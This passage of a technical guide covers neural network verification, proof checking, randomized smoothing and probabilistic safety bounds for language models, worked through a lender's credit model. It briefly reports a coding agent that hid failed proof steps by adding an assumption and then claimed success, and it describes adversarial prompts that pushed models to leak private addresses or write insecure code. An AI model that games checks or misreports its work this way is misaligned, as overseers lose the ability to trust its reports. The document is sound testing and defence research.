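| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |

Agate is an early-stage tool, and its developer attributes its errors to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The results on the safeNLP text classifiers fit that explanation, since Agate had 661 errors there and α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples to 662 properties. Most of Agate's errors were probably correct verdicts with corrupted counterexamples, which would waste a developer's time but wouldn't put an unsafe model into service.

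The figures for the two established tools, NeuralSAT and nnenum, are harder to interpret because they don't separate false proofs from bad counterexamples. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors on safeNLP, and nnenum made 54 of its 58 there. NeuralSAT's other eight errors, and α,β-CROWN's only one, came on a 2026 benchmark modelled on SoundnessBench. The counts may also be too low, because a tool that "proves" a false property earns points for a correct answer if nobody finds a valid counterexample.

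### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can output a proof of its "proved" verdict for a second, much simpler program to check, with the aim of making the verdict as easy to check as a counterexample. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced this approach for Marabou.

The two-unit network from the previous section shows what such a proof contains. A counterexample would need *f* to be below −0.5. The proof first splits the problem according to whether the second unit is on or off. If the unit is on, *f* equals *p* − *d*, where *p* is the first unit's output, and any counterexample would have to satisfy three conditions:

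$$p - s \ge 0, \qquad x_2 \ge 0, \qquad -0.5 - (p - d) > 0 .$$

The proof supplies the multipliers 1, 2 and 1. Multiplying the conditions by these numbers and adding them gives

$$(p - s) + 2x_2 - 0.5 - p + d > 0 .$$

Because *s* − *d* is 2*x*₂, the left side reduces to −0.5, which gives −0.5 > 0. That is impossible, so this branch contains no counterexample. Finding the right multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only arithmetic. The checker repeats this arithmetic for the other branch and confirms that the two branches cover every case.

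The checker can have faults of its own. Marabou's original checker used floating-point arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), so rounding could affect it too. In *PICID* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues extended Marabou to write proofs in a standard format that an independent checker can read. That checker uses exact arithmetic and has far less code than the verifier, although nobody has formally verified it.

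More than 99% of the PICID proofs that the independent checker could finish checking were valid. In one control task, however, PICID wrongly reported that a property held, although Marabou had found a counterexample. PICID's proof had a gap where its calculations may have become unstable, so a developer who insisted on a complete proof would have rejected the verdict. In two other cases, the checker found that the proof was invalid. The property may still hold in such cases, but the developer needs better evidence.

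These proofs take a lot of computing time. The parallel version of PICID reported 110 of 180 ACAS Xu properties as proved, taking about 10 minutes each on average. Checking took another 17 minutes on average, and 11 proofs were too large to check within the limits on time and memory. NeuralSAT proved 135 of the properties in little more than a minute each, but its own checker confirmed only 58. The largest networks in the PICID tests had 1,024 units. Researchers are trying to reduce the computation needed. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), for example, removes steps that the final argument doesn't need.

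PICID's proofs also don't cover preprocessing, in which the program simplifies the problem before the main search. On safeNLP, preprocessing alone settled 46 of the 246 properties that the non-parallel version reported as proved, so those 46 came with no proof. The competition doesn't require proofs yet, but its organisers want to require them eventually.

### A verifier written by AI

Vibecheck made no recorded errors and answered all 100 SAT ReLU problems correctly, which would be impressive for any new verifier. But its developers had an AI model, mostly Opus 4.8, write the code, and many of the competition's benchmarks were public beforehand. An AI agent that can run a benchmark repeatedly may fix only the faults that the benchmark exposes.

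AI agents can also cheat. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites a coding agent that silenced failed proof steps by adding an assumption, then reported success. Philipp's own system treats both AI agents and solvers as untrusted. AI agents write a small checker and a proof that the checker is correct, and a person reviews only the statement of what the checker must guarantee. The system accepts a solver's answer only if the checker approves the evidence for it. It deals with logic solvers and ordinary software, but the same approach would suit neural networks.

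With this system, Philipp found soundness faults in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, including z3, which other verification tools depend on. In tests with planted faults, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that checked the agents' work let faults through in six places. One test swapped two exit commands in a checker, which made it print "verified" for every proof it rejected. The altered checker still passed verification because its proof of correctness didn't cover the printed verdict. Philipp then extended the proof to cover it.

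For an important property, the lender should ask for a proof that an independent program can check. If the tool can't supply one, the lender can run a second verifier that shares as little code as possible with the first. The lender shouldn't reject Vibecheck just because AI wrote it, and it shouldn't trust α,β-CROWN completely even though people wrote that tool.

### Checking the system that will run

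Even a correct, independently checked proof applies only to exact arithmetic unless the property describes the rounding, so the lender also needs to test the system that will score real applicants. It can rerun every counterexample and search for new ones on that system, since a search on another machine may miss failures that rounding causes. It can also compare accuracy on the same test data across every processor and batch size it plans to use. That comparison would have exposed most of the sabotaged digit networks, but not the one whose trigger never occurred in any tested environment.

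A more thorough solution is to verify the code that will run, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of C code for testing tools that attempt this, from single activation functions to whole networks. Each comes with a property that the test set's creators already knew to hold or fail.

The lender's small model is a good candidate for this approach. If it always runs on one processor, with the same software and a fixed order of operations, a verifier can follow that order and round in the same way. According to Szász and colleagues, interval bounds are then sound for the deployed model. The lender would have to verify the model again after any update that changed the order or the precision. It could also convert the model to whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors are easier to bound, and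 verify that version. Large models that run on many graphics processors are much harder to verify, because the order of additions can change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues knew of no verifier that was sound under those conditions.

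## Bounding how often a model fails when proof is out of reach

If the verifier runs out of time on the lender's rule about approving high earners, the lender can still test the rule on real applicants. If the model approves all 300 randomly chosen applicants who qualify, the lender can put an upper bound on how often the model rejects such people, though it hasn't proved that the model never does.

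### What a clean test shows

If the model rejected 1% of qualifying applicants, it would approve 300 in a row only about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. A higher rejection rate would make such a run even less likely. The lender can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

This limit comes from the Clopper–Pearson interval, which two statisticians published in 1934. The upper limit is the failure rate at which a result as good as the observed one would have only a 5% chance. With no failures in *n* independent trials, it is the rate *p* for which

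$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

One rejection among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Statisticians often quote a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no rejections in 300 trials, its upper limit is 1.2%. For the weak slice of young self-employed applicants, which had 72 errors in 300 records, the two-sided interval runs from about 19% to 29%.

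The simplest textbook interval adds a margin to either side of the measured failure rate, based on the rate's estimated variability. After 300 trials with no failures, that margin is zero, so the interval wrongly implies that the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this kind of approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred examples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several alternatives on small tests and recommends the Wilson interval, which gave a better balance between narrowness and reliability. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the Clopper–Pearson interval is wider, but is guaranteed to include the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level. A developer making a safety claim should prefer Clopper–Pearson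 because of that guarantee.

The trials also have to be independent. If a developer asks a chatbot 30 questions ten times each, the 300 answers aren't 300 independent trials, because the failures may all come from one or two questions. Even if every answer is acceptable, the developer can only conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 9.5% of such questions would produce at least one failure in ten tries. A lender that wants limits for many slices at once also has to calculate each limit at a higher confidence level, just as it corrects for many tests when it searches for weak slices.

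Large tests can still miss rare failures. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses on average, a test with 10,000 examples will contain no failures 37% of the time. Over a million uses, the model will fail about 100 times. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, and a person or an automated system has to check the result of each one. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million such trials.

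### Randomized smoothing

For image classifiers, randomized smoothing turns a sampled rate into a guarantee about every small change to a photograph. The developer makes thousands of copies of the photograph, adds random noise to every brightness value in each copy, and runs the classifier on all of them. The system answers with the label the classifier gives most often, or gives no answer if no label leads by a statistically clear margin.

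A small change to the photograph shifts all its noisy copies slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. Suppose 90% of the copies get the label "cat". The vote is easiest to overturn when a flat boundary separates the "cat" copies from all the others. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, 10% of the copies fall across the boundary when the photograph is 1.28σ from it. An attacker would therefore have to move the photograph by at least 1.28σ to bring the "cat" vote down to 50%.

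Cohen and colleagues proved the general result in 2019. If the winning label has a probability *p* above one half, no change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the brightness values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody knows *p* exactly, so the program uses a lower limit from the sampled votes. With 9,000 votes out of 10,000 and 99.9% confidence, the limit is about 0.89. If σ is 0.5, the certified radius is then about 0.61.

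The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit for *p* is 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. With σ at 0.5, the program can't certify any change larger than 1.6. More noise raises the cap but makes the photographs harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports tests on small photographs from CIFAR-10. A classifier with σ at 0.25 was 86.6% accurate but had no certificates at a radius of 1. With σ at 1, accuracy was 48.0%, but 19.3% of the photographs were both correctly classified and certified at that radius.

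Sun and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by choosing the noise level separately for each photograph. Their first model picks the level, and smoothing certifies that small changes to the photograph wouldn't alter that choice. A second model then classifies the photograph with that much noise. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, and their chances of error add up.

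Most classifiers do badly on noisy images, so researchers often put a denoiser in front, usually a diffusion model of the kind that generates pictures. The denoiser can introduce errors of its own. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for the noise that led to the most damaging errors and trained the classifier on the resulting images. The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs that each system classified correctly and certified at each radius:

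| System | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One noise level, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| One noise level, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, noise chosen per photograph | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, better of two noise levels | 79% | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

The first three rows come from Sun and colleagues, whose method chooses the noise level for each photograph. At every radius in the table, one of the fixed noise levels did better, so on ImageNet the method mainly helps a developer who doesn't know in advance which radius will matter. Hedayatnia and colleagues have the best figures, but they tested only 100 photographs, so the true share behind their 56% at a radius of 1.5 could be anywhere from about 46% to 66%.

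A radius of 1.5 is small to a human viewer. Changing each of the 150,528 brightness values in a standard ImageNet photograph by one step out of 255 moves it a distance of 1.52. Still, the verifiers in the 2026 competition struggled to prove robustness to one-step changes for networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Smoothing works on the classifier in the last row, which has 87 million parameters, and its denoiser, which has another 552 million, because it only has to run them.

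However, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The guarantee also covers the vote, not the original classifier, so the released system has to run the classifier many times for every photograph, which makes it slower. Sun and colleagues took 14 seconds to certify one small photograph with 10,000 copies using ordinary smoothing, and 23 seconds using their own method.

### Adding up a language model's possible responses

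A verifier that can only query a model cannot feasibly prove that a property holds for every prompt. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that it may need as many queries as there are possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) takes one prompt at a time and bounds the probability that the model's response is acceptable. A fixed rule or program, called an oracle, decides whether each response is acceptable. BEAVER calculates the bounds from probabilities read directly from the model, rather than estimating from a few random responses as ordinary sampling would.

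A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If the first token has a probability of 0.5 and the second has a probability of 0.6 after it, the pair has a probability of 0.3. The possible responses form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and the probabilities of all the branch ends add up to 1. BEAVER explores part of this tree and keeps three totals, for the responses the oracle has accepted, the responses it has rejected, and everything still unexplored. If *P* is the chance of an acceptable response, then

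$$\text{accepted} \;\le\; P \;\le\; \text{accepted} + \text{unexplored} .$$

Suppose BEAVER has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.6 and violating responses with a total of 0.3, which leaves 0.1 unexplored. The chance of an acceptable response is then at least 0.6, if every unexplored response is a violation, and at most 0.7, if none is. If BEAVER next finds that an unexplored response with a probability of 0.06 is acceptable, the lower bound rises to 0.66. The bounds are valid no matter when BEAVER stops.

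BEAVER always expands the most probable unexplored branch. Adding a token cannot make a sequence more probable, so this order reaches every sequence above a chosen probability, called the tolerance, without expanding any below it. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order can reach the same tolerance with fewer runs of the model.

In the paper's example, a toy model suggests a command for listing files. The oracle rejects any response that includes a command to delete files or change permissions. After eight runs, the bounds are 0.58 and 0.91. The upper bound is still high because the program has followed only one of the forbidden commands to its end. If the program rejects a forbidden command as soon as it appears, it saves three runs and the upper bound falls to 0.83. This shortcut is valid only if nothing the model adds later can make the response acceptable.

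### What BEAVER found

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, using 300 prompts per task. In the privacy task, each prompt listed five names with their email addresses and asked for a sixth person's address. The oracle rejected any response that contained one of 3,294 real addresses from the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. The other two tasks were to complete C or C++ code and to finish a sentence that invited a toxic continuation. Every prompt also included instructions that pushed the model to misbehave, such as a claim that the model was restoring a damaged database.

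They called a prompt risky if BEAVER showed that the probability of a violating response was more than 10%, and safe if it showed that the probability of an acceptable response was at least 90%. They left the remaining prompts unclassified. The table gives the number of risky prompts out of 300. The figure in brackets is the lower end of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of all such prompts that BEAVER would find risky.

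| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 (45.2%) | 103 (29.0%) | 54 (13.8%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 (42.6%) | 117 (33.4%) | 281 (90.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 (48.2%) | 120 (34.4%) | 262 (83.0%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 (46.5%) | 97 (27.1%) | 93 (25.8%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 (44.5%) | 155 (45.9%) | 279 (89.5%) |

For privacy, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were therefore risky for every model. The models' ranking depended heavily on the task. Qwen3-4B had by far the fewest risky prompts for toxicity, but about as many as Gemma-3-12B for insecure code.

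On toxicity, BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based program with the same limit on model runs. The ratio was 1.2 on code. On privacy, the two programs found almost the same number, but the sampling-based program needed about 13 times as many runs.

The comparison held sampling to a stricter standard than a developer needs. The sampling program also had to provide certainty, so it could count only the exact probabilities of the different responses it drew, and repeats added nothing. A developer who accepts a small chance of error can instead use the failure rate among the samples. In Gemma-3-12B's toxicity tests, violating responses made up at least 68% of the probability on average. If the true rate for a prompt were 10% or less, the chance of getting seven or more toxic responses in a sample of ten would be below 1 in 100,000. Sampling ten responses takes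 at most 320 runs of the model, while BEAVER used an average of 595.

BEAVER is most useful when a model concentrates its probability on a few responses, as it did with email addresses in the privacy task. There, BEAVER needed only 15 to 26 runs per prompt and left an average of at most 4.3% of the probability unresolved. Longer text is much harder, because a model can phrase the same answer in thousands of ways, each with a tiny probability. For Qwen3-4B, lowering the tolerance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 took five times as many runs for code and seven times as many for toxicity. Even then, an average of 15% of the probability for code and 18% for toxicity stayed unresolved. BEAVER certified 93 of the 300 code prompts and 151 of the 300 toxicity prompts as safe, meaning a failure rate of at most 10%, but it left about a third of the prompts in each task undecided. To show that the failure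 rate for a prompt is below 1%, BEAVER would have to leave less than 1% of the probability unresolved. Three hundred sampled responses without a failure could show that the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, however varied the wording.

Refusals can be hard to certify for the same reason. In a separate experiment with two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, Wadhwa and colleagues held the reasoning fixed and applied BEAVER to the answer. When one model's reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request, BEAVER certified the answer as risky in 9 of 301 cases and as safe in one. Most of the rest remained undecided because the model could word its refusal in many ways.

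In the same experiment, when a model's reasoning included draft code that passed the oracle's check, BEAVER still certified the final answer as risky 22% of the time for one model and 49% for the other. A developer who checked only the reasoning would have missed these risky answers. In the examples the researchers inspected, the draft stopped just before the insecure line and the answer added it.

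BEAVER's guarantees hold only under narrow conditions. The tests capped responses at a sentence or two (16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks) and treated any response cut off at the limit as complete. The program needs the probability of each next token, so developers and people who can download the model can use it, but not customers who receive only its text. The bounds apply to the model's unmodified probabilities, which many products change to make the output less random. The bounds also depend on the computed values of those probabilities, which can vary slightly from run to run.

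The guarantees also depend on the quality of the oracle, which has to be deterministic and is given only the response. The privacy oracle, for example, couldn't distinguish an address the model had memorised from one it had guessed from the pattern of the other five. A simple rule for what counts as private makes the probability exact, but the definition may still be wrong.

### Lower bounds on rare harm

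A developer may only want to know whether a model can give a harmful response, and the minimum probability that it will. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree for harmful responses and add up the probabilities of those they find. The total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, because any harmful responses the search missed would only add to it.

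The search favours branches that are both fairly probable and close to a direction in the model's internal activations associated with harm. Probability alone is a poor guide because a model trained to be safe rarely puts harmful responses in its likeliest branches. The direction is computed before the search, as the difference between the model's average activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt. If the direction is misleading, the search finds fewer harmful responses, but the lower bound remains valid.

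In four experiments, Nazeri and colleagues asked models from Microsoft and Meta for help with dangerous or illegal activities. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling produced about 11 to 95 responses per setting, none of them harmful. The Clopper–Pearson upper limits on the probability of a harmful response ranged from about 4% to 28%. The guided search usually found harmful responses with the same budget, but its lower bounds on that probability were at most 1.3 in a million, and one was below 1 in 10³³.

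A failure probability of 1.3 in a million matters for a product that gets the same request millions of times, while one near 10⁻³³ has no practical importance. Even at 1.3 in a million, a developer would need hundreds of thousands of samples to expect to see one failure. Both figures are lower bounds, and the true probabilities could be far higher. In the setting with the highest lower bound, sampling could show only that the probability was below 10%, which is about 75,000 times that bound. The search may be more useful for the examples it finds. In one experiment, it found an odd first token that the model almost never produced but that reliably led to harmful answers. Developers can use such examples in further training.

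Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with their own version of this search on 50 prompts per task and two models. On the code task, BEAVER certified 19 and 18 prompts as risky for the two models, against 12 and 13 for the guided search. On toxicity, the counts were 8 and 47, against 6 and 20. The guided search couldn't certify any prompt as safe, because finding no harm in part of the tree doesn't rule it out elsewhere. The comparison counted only prompts with more than a 10% chance of a violation, so it doesn't show which method is better at finding harms that happen once in a million responses.

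Other researchers estimate the rate of rare harms without guaranteeing a bound on it. Importance sampling, for example, draws responses from an unsafe version of the model and corrects for how likely the released model is to write them. If the released model is a thousand times less likely to write a particular response, each appearance of that response counts as a thousandth. This takes far fewer samples, but Nazeri and colleagues note that such methods don't guarantee accuracy.

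### Prompts that fail only after many tries

Safety tests often collect just a few responses per prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) repeated the same prompts many times and found harmful responses at every tested setting of temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. It concludes that three or fewer responses can't show that a prompt is free of failures. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), tests with that few responses found no failures on a large majority of prompts for several models, which made the models look safer than they were.

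Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how many failures a brief test misses. They gave 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark to two small models and collected 5 responses to each prompt, then another 150 in a separate run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
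| Prompts with no failure in 5 responses | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of those, prompts that failed in the 150 | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The overall failure rate hardly changed, because five responses to each of several thousand prompts already make a large sample. But five responses per prompt are too few to identify which prompts cause failures. A prompt with a 2% failure rate has a 90% chance of producing no failures in five responses, and a 95% chance of producing at least one in 150. Many prompts with a few responses each are therefore enough to estimate the average, but finding and fixing the failures requires more responses per prompt.

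Testing every prompt 150 times takes a lot of computing, so Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to predict which of the clean prompts would fail later. The 10% it ranked most dangerous included 25.4% of the later failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, while a random choice would be expected to include 10%. For Qwen, picking the prompts most similar to those that had already failed worked almost as well. Retesting prompts similar to known failures is a sensible place to start, but roughly three-quarters or more of the later failures lay outside the top 10%.

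Some of these failures may be mistakes by the language model that judged the responses. On 200 responses that a person also rated, the judge agreed with the person 80% of the time. It caught 76% of the failures, and the person disagreed with 19% of its flags. Even if a judge wrongly flagged only one harmless response in 1,000, about 14% of safe prompts would appear to fail at least once in 150 tries. And if a judge catches only 76% of failures, 300 responses without a flag show that the true failure rate is below about 1.3%, not 1%. A developer should therefore have someone read the flagged responses and a sample of the others.

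### From test prompts to users' prompts

A Clopper–Pearson limit applies to future use only if the test examples are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive. Suppose a chatbot fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 20% of hostile prompts, which are written to make it misbehave. A test of only ordinary prompts would give an estimated failure rate of about 0.1%. If 1% of real prompts are hostile, the actual rate will be about 0.3%. Testing more ordinary prompts would narrow the confidence interval around 0.1% but would not correct this error.

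The 42% for privacy depends on the choice of prompts in the same way. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts from a set of 10,000, which they built from 50 requests and variations on a single set of misleading instructions. The figure is a sound lower limit for that set, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users or a more inventive attacker would receive a private address. Broadwater and Broadwater likewise warn that they haven't tested their ranking on real traffic.

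A bound for a single input holds regardless of which inputs are common, but it covers only that input. With smoothing, the developer can calculate a new certificate for each photograph that arrives after release, since this requires no label. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt for code and toxicity, which is too slow for most chatbots, but a developer could run it in advance on fixed prompts, such as a standard request that a company sends thousands of times a day. If the model's use changes after release, the developer needs a new test.

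A low average failure rate also gives little protection against someone who can choose the prompt and try again. A chatbot that fails on 1% of responses might fail 1% of the time on every prompt, or every time on 1% of prompts. In the first case, a person who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one failure. In the second, a person who finds one of the bad prompts can share it, and the chatbot will fail for everyone who uses it.

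## Combining the two for a release decision

Before deciding whether to release its model, the lender needs evidence from slicing, verification and random sampling, because each finds different failures.

| Failure | Slicing | Verification | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common error in a describable group, such as young self-employed applicants | Finds it | Misses it | Counts the errors but doesn't locate them |
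| A rare input in a known region, such as one rejected high earner in a million | Almost always misses it | Finds it or rules it out, if the verifier finishes | Limits how often it can happen |
| A broken rule, such as a raise that lowers the score | Usually misses it | Finds it or rules it out, if the verifier finishes | Finds it if violations are common |
| An error under a change that nobody has formalised, such as a new way of paying workers | Finds it if the test data include enough cases | Misses it | Counts it if the sample includes such cases |

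Slicing finds the common error because the lender has labels for 300 young self-employed applicants, but a verifier can't find it because nobody can write a formula for who will repay a loan. A verifier can find the rare input much more easily than slicing can, because it checks every possible applicant in the region, however unusual. If the model rejects one high earner in a million, a sample of 10,000 high earners has only a 1% chance of including one who is rejected.

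Slicing can miss a broken rule even if it affects many applicants, because an error rate compares each decision with its label, not with the decision for another applicant. The verifier can't check for a change that nobody has described as a range of inputs. For example, companies might start paying people daily through an app, and the model might misread their income. If the lender's recent records include a few hundred of these workers, their error rate can reveal the problem.

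### A slice as an input region

The slice "self-employed and under 25" also describes a region that a verifier can check. The lender limits age and employment type, and gives every other attribute its full range:

$$18 \le \text{age} \le 24,\quad \text{self-employed} = 1,\quad \text{employee} = 0,\quad 0 \le \text{income} \le 500{,}000,\ \dots$$

Separate limits on numeric attributes form a box, which verifiers accept as an input region. Categorical attributes need more care because a network usually has a separate input, set to 0 or 1, for each possible value. If the lender lets the inputs for "tenant" and "owner" range freely between 0 and 1, the box will include people who are half of each. The lender can avoid this by using one box per type of housing. The format that Ladner and colleagues describe allows several boxes in one property, but two unrestricted categorical attributes with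 four and five values would already need 20 boxes.

This works only if the attributes that define the slice are inputs to the model. The slice "photos taken in snow" can't be expressed as a range of values for each pixel, so a developer who finds it can't pass it directly to a verifier.

Suppose the lender asks whether a higher income can lower the score of any applicant inside its box. The verifier returns a 23-year-old with eleven credit cards whose score falls from 0.52 to 0.49 when income rises from $41,000 to $43,000. The approval threshold is 0.5, so the lender would approve this person at the lower income and reject them at the higher one. None of the lender's 10,000 records resembles this applicant.

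The slice test found an error rate of 24%, but it covers only the kinds of applicant in the records. The verifier found a failure that isn't in the records. Because that case has no label, the verifier's result doesn't show whether approving or rejecting this person is the right decision.

### Turning a weak slice into a fairness property

A weak slice can suggest what to verify. If most of the 72 errors are rejections of people who would have repaid, the model may be treating youth itself as a risk. The lender can test this by trying to verify that two self-employed applicants who differ only in age always get the same decision. If the verifier proves this property, age alone doesn't explain the errors, and the lender can look at other causes such as short credit histories. A counterexample would show that age can change a decision, but not that it caused the 72 errors.

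This is an example of individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people alike. With *z* for protected attributes, such as race or sex, and *x* for all the others, one version is

$$|f(x,z_1) - f(x,z_2)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and all } z_1, z_2 .$$

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains how a developer can check whether changing only the protected attributes can shift a model's score by more than ε. The developer gives a verifier two copies of the network whose inputs match on every other attribute, and the verifier searches for a pair of inputs whose scores differ by more than that amount.

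*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) tested a local version of this on two small networks that predict income from census data. For each person in a sample, the tool tried to prove that the prediction would stay the same, first if only a sensitive attribute changed, then if the other attributes also changed slightly.

| Allowed change in other attributes | Network with 24 hidden units: proved fair | Time per person | Network with 50 hidden units: proved fair | Time per person |
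|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 0.8 s | 87% | 0.7 s |
| 0.01 | 87% | 0.9 s | 86% | 2.6 s |
| 0.05 | 69% | 2.2 s | 71% | 21.8 s |
| 0.10 | 22% | 5.5 s | 27% | 98.7 s |

The first row needs hardly any verification. If the sensitive attribute has only two recorded values, a developer can run the model on both and compare the predictions. A proof becomes useful when other attributes can also vary, because there are then too many combinations to try. A fair model can still have a low figure in the last row, because the tool may have reached no answer for some people, and a larger region also contains people whose circumstances differ enough to justify different predictions.

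These proofs cover the sampled people and those close to them. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) attempted the harder task of checking individual fairness for every possible input. Their tool, HyFair, encodes two copies of the network as a mixed-integer program and searches for the largest difference in score. It found more violations than an earlier verifier, Fairify, on 17 of the 20 networks tested, which had 10 to 318 units each.

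The paper also treats two bank-marketing networks as certified fair because HyFair found no violation in them. But Fairify found violations in both, averaging 8.4 per run in one. If those violations are real, neither network is fair. The solver had a 100-second limit, so it may have run out of time without proving anything. A developer should check that "no violation found" in a fairness report means the solver finished.

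Networks can differ a lot in how often they are unfair. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) tested ordinarily trained networks and found that the share of cases that met its individual fairness condition ranged from 25.6% on law-school data to 96.8% on census data.

Individual fairness doesn't guarantee similar error rates across groups. A model that doesn't use age can still be wrong more often about young people, perhaps because their credit histories contain less information. To verify a property about group rates, a developer also needs a probability distribution that describes how common each kind of applicant is. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* covers methods for this kind of verification, including one that repeatedly divides the input region and calculates upper and lower limits on the probabilities for each group. The reliability of the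 result depends on how accurate the assumed distribution is.

### Grouping counterexamples into slices

A verifier may return thousands of counterexamples, and a developer can't investigate them one by one. On one of the census networks, HyFair collected about 2,245 cases in which protected attributes changed the score. It ranked them by how many five-point bands the score could reach when only those attributes changed. In the worst cases, about four of the 2,245, the score could reach 19 of the 20 bands.

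HyFair then generated people similar to a severe case and trained a decision tree to separate those with widely varying scores from the rest. Each branch of the tree is a set of conditions, such as working roughly 39 to 64 hours a week and having a capital gain of at most $11,000. These conditions define a slice in the same form a slice-finding program would use.

*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated hiring program in which a lower college rank is better. The program hires anyone whose rank is at most 5, or less than their years of experience plus 5. It never reads ethnicity, but the simulation adds 5 to the college rank of people in one ethnic group. An applicant outside that group with 13 years of experience and a rank of 16 is hired, because 16 is less than 18. The same applicant in that group would have a rank of 21 and be rejected.

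This hiring program would satisfy a property that changed only ethnicity and held college rank fixed, so proving that property would not reveal the discrimination. The researchers' tool, Remi, therefore changes ethnicity together with anything that depends on it. It found that the outcome depended on ethnicity for 2,250 of 30,000 simulated applicants. A decision tree turned these cases into 97 rules that covered 98% of them. One rule covered 301 cases in which applicants had a college rank of about 15 to 17 and about 12 to 15 years of experience.

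The program's code explains why so many rules were necessary. Nearly all the unfair cases have an original rank between the applicant's years of experience and that number plus 5. These cases form one diagonal strip on a graph of rank against experience, but a decision tree has to cover the strip with many small rectangles. A developer who reads the rules should therefore look for relationships between attributes as well as limits on each one.

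Remi can also use the rules as guardrails, which block a decision or send it to a person when an applicant falls into an unfair region. For neural networks, this reduced individual discriminatory decisions by 40% to 70%. The lender would need to count how many fair decisions the guardrails blocked.

To find out how common a group of counterexamples is, the lender has to filter its real records by the conditions the counterexamples share. Suppose its monotonicity counterexamples all have more than ten credit cards, and 40 of the 10,000 records match. It can raise the incomes in those 40 records and rerun the model to see how many lose points, which requires no labels. It can also use the existing labels to count wrong decisions. If no records match, the failure may be very rare among its customers, but the model still breaks the rule.

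### Finding where a property holds

One counterexample is enough to disprove a property for a whole region, even if the property holds almost everywhere in it. A preimage method calculates the part where it does hold. The preimage of a set of outputs *O* is the set of inputs that produce them:

$$\{x \in \mathcal{X} : f(x) \in O\}.$$

For example, the property "*f* is at least 0.5" is false for the two-unit network from the section on running a verifier, because *f* is 0.4 at (0.6, 0.2). Working through the units' on and off cases shows that the property holds exactly where *x*₂ is at least 0.25 and *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at least 0.5, a four-sided shape covering 42% of the region.

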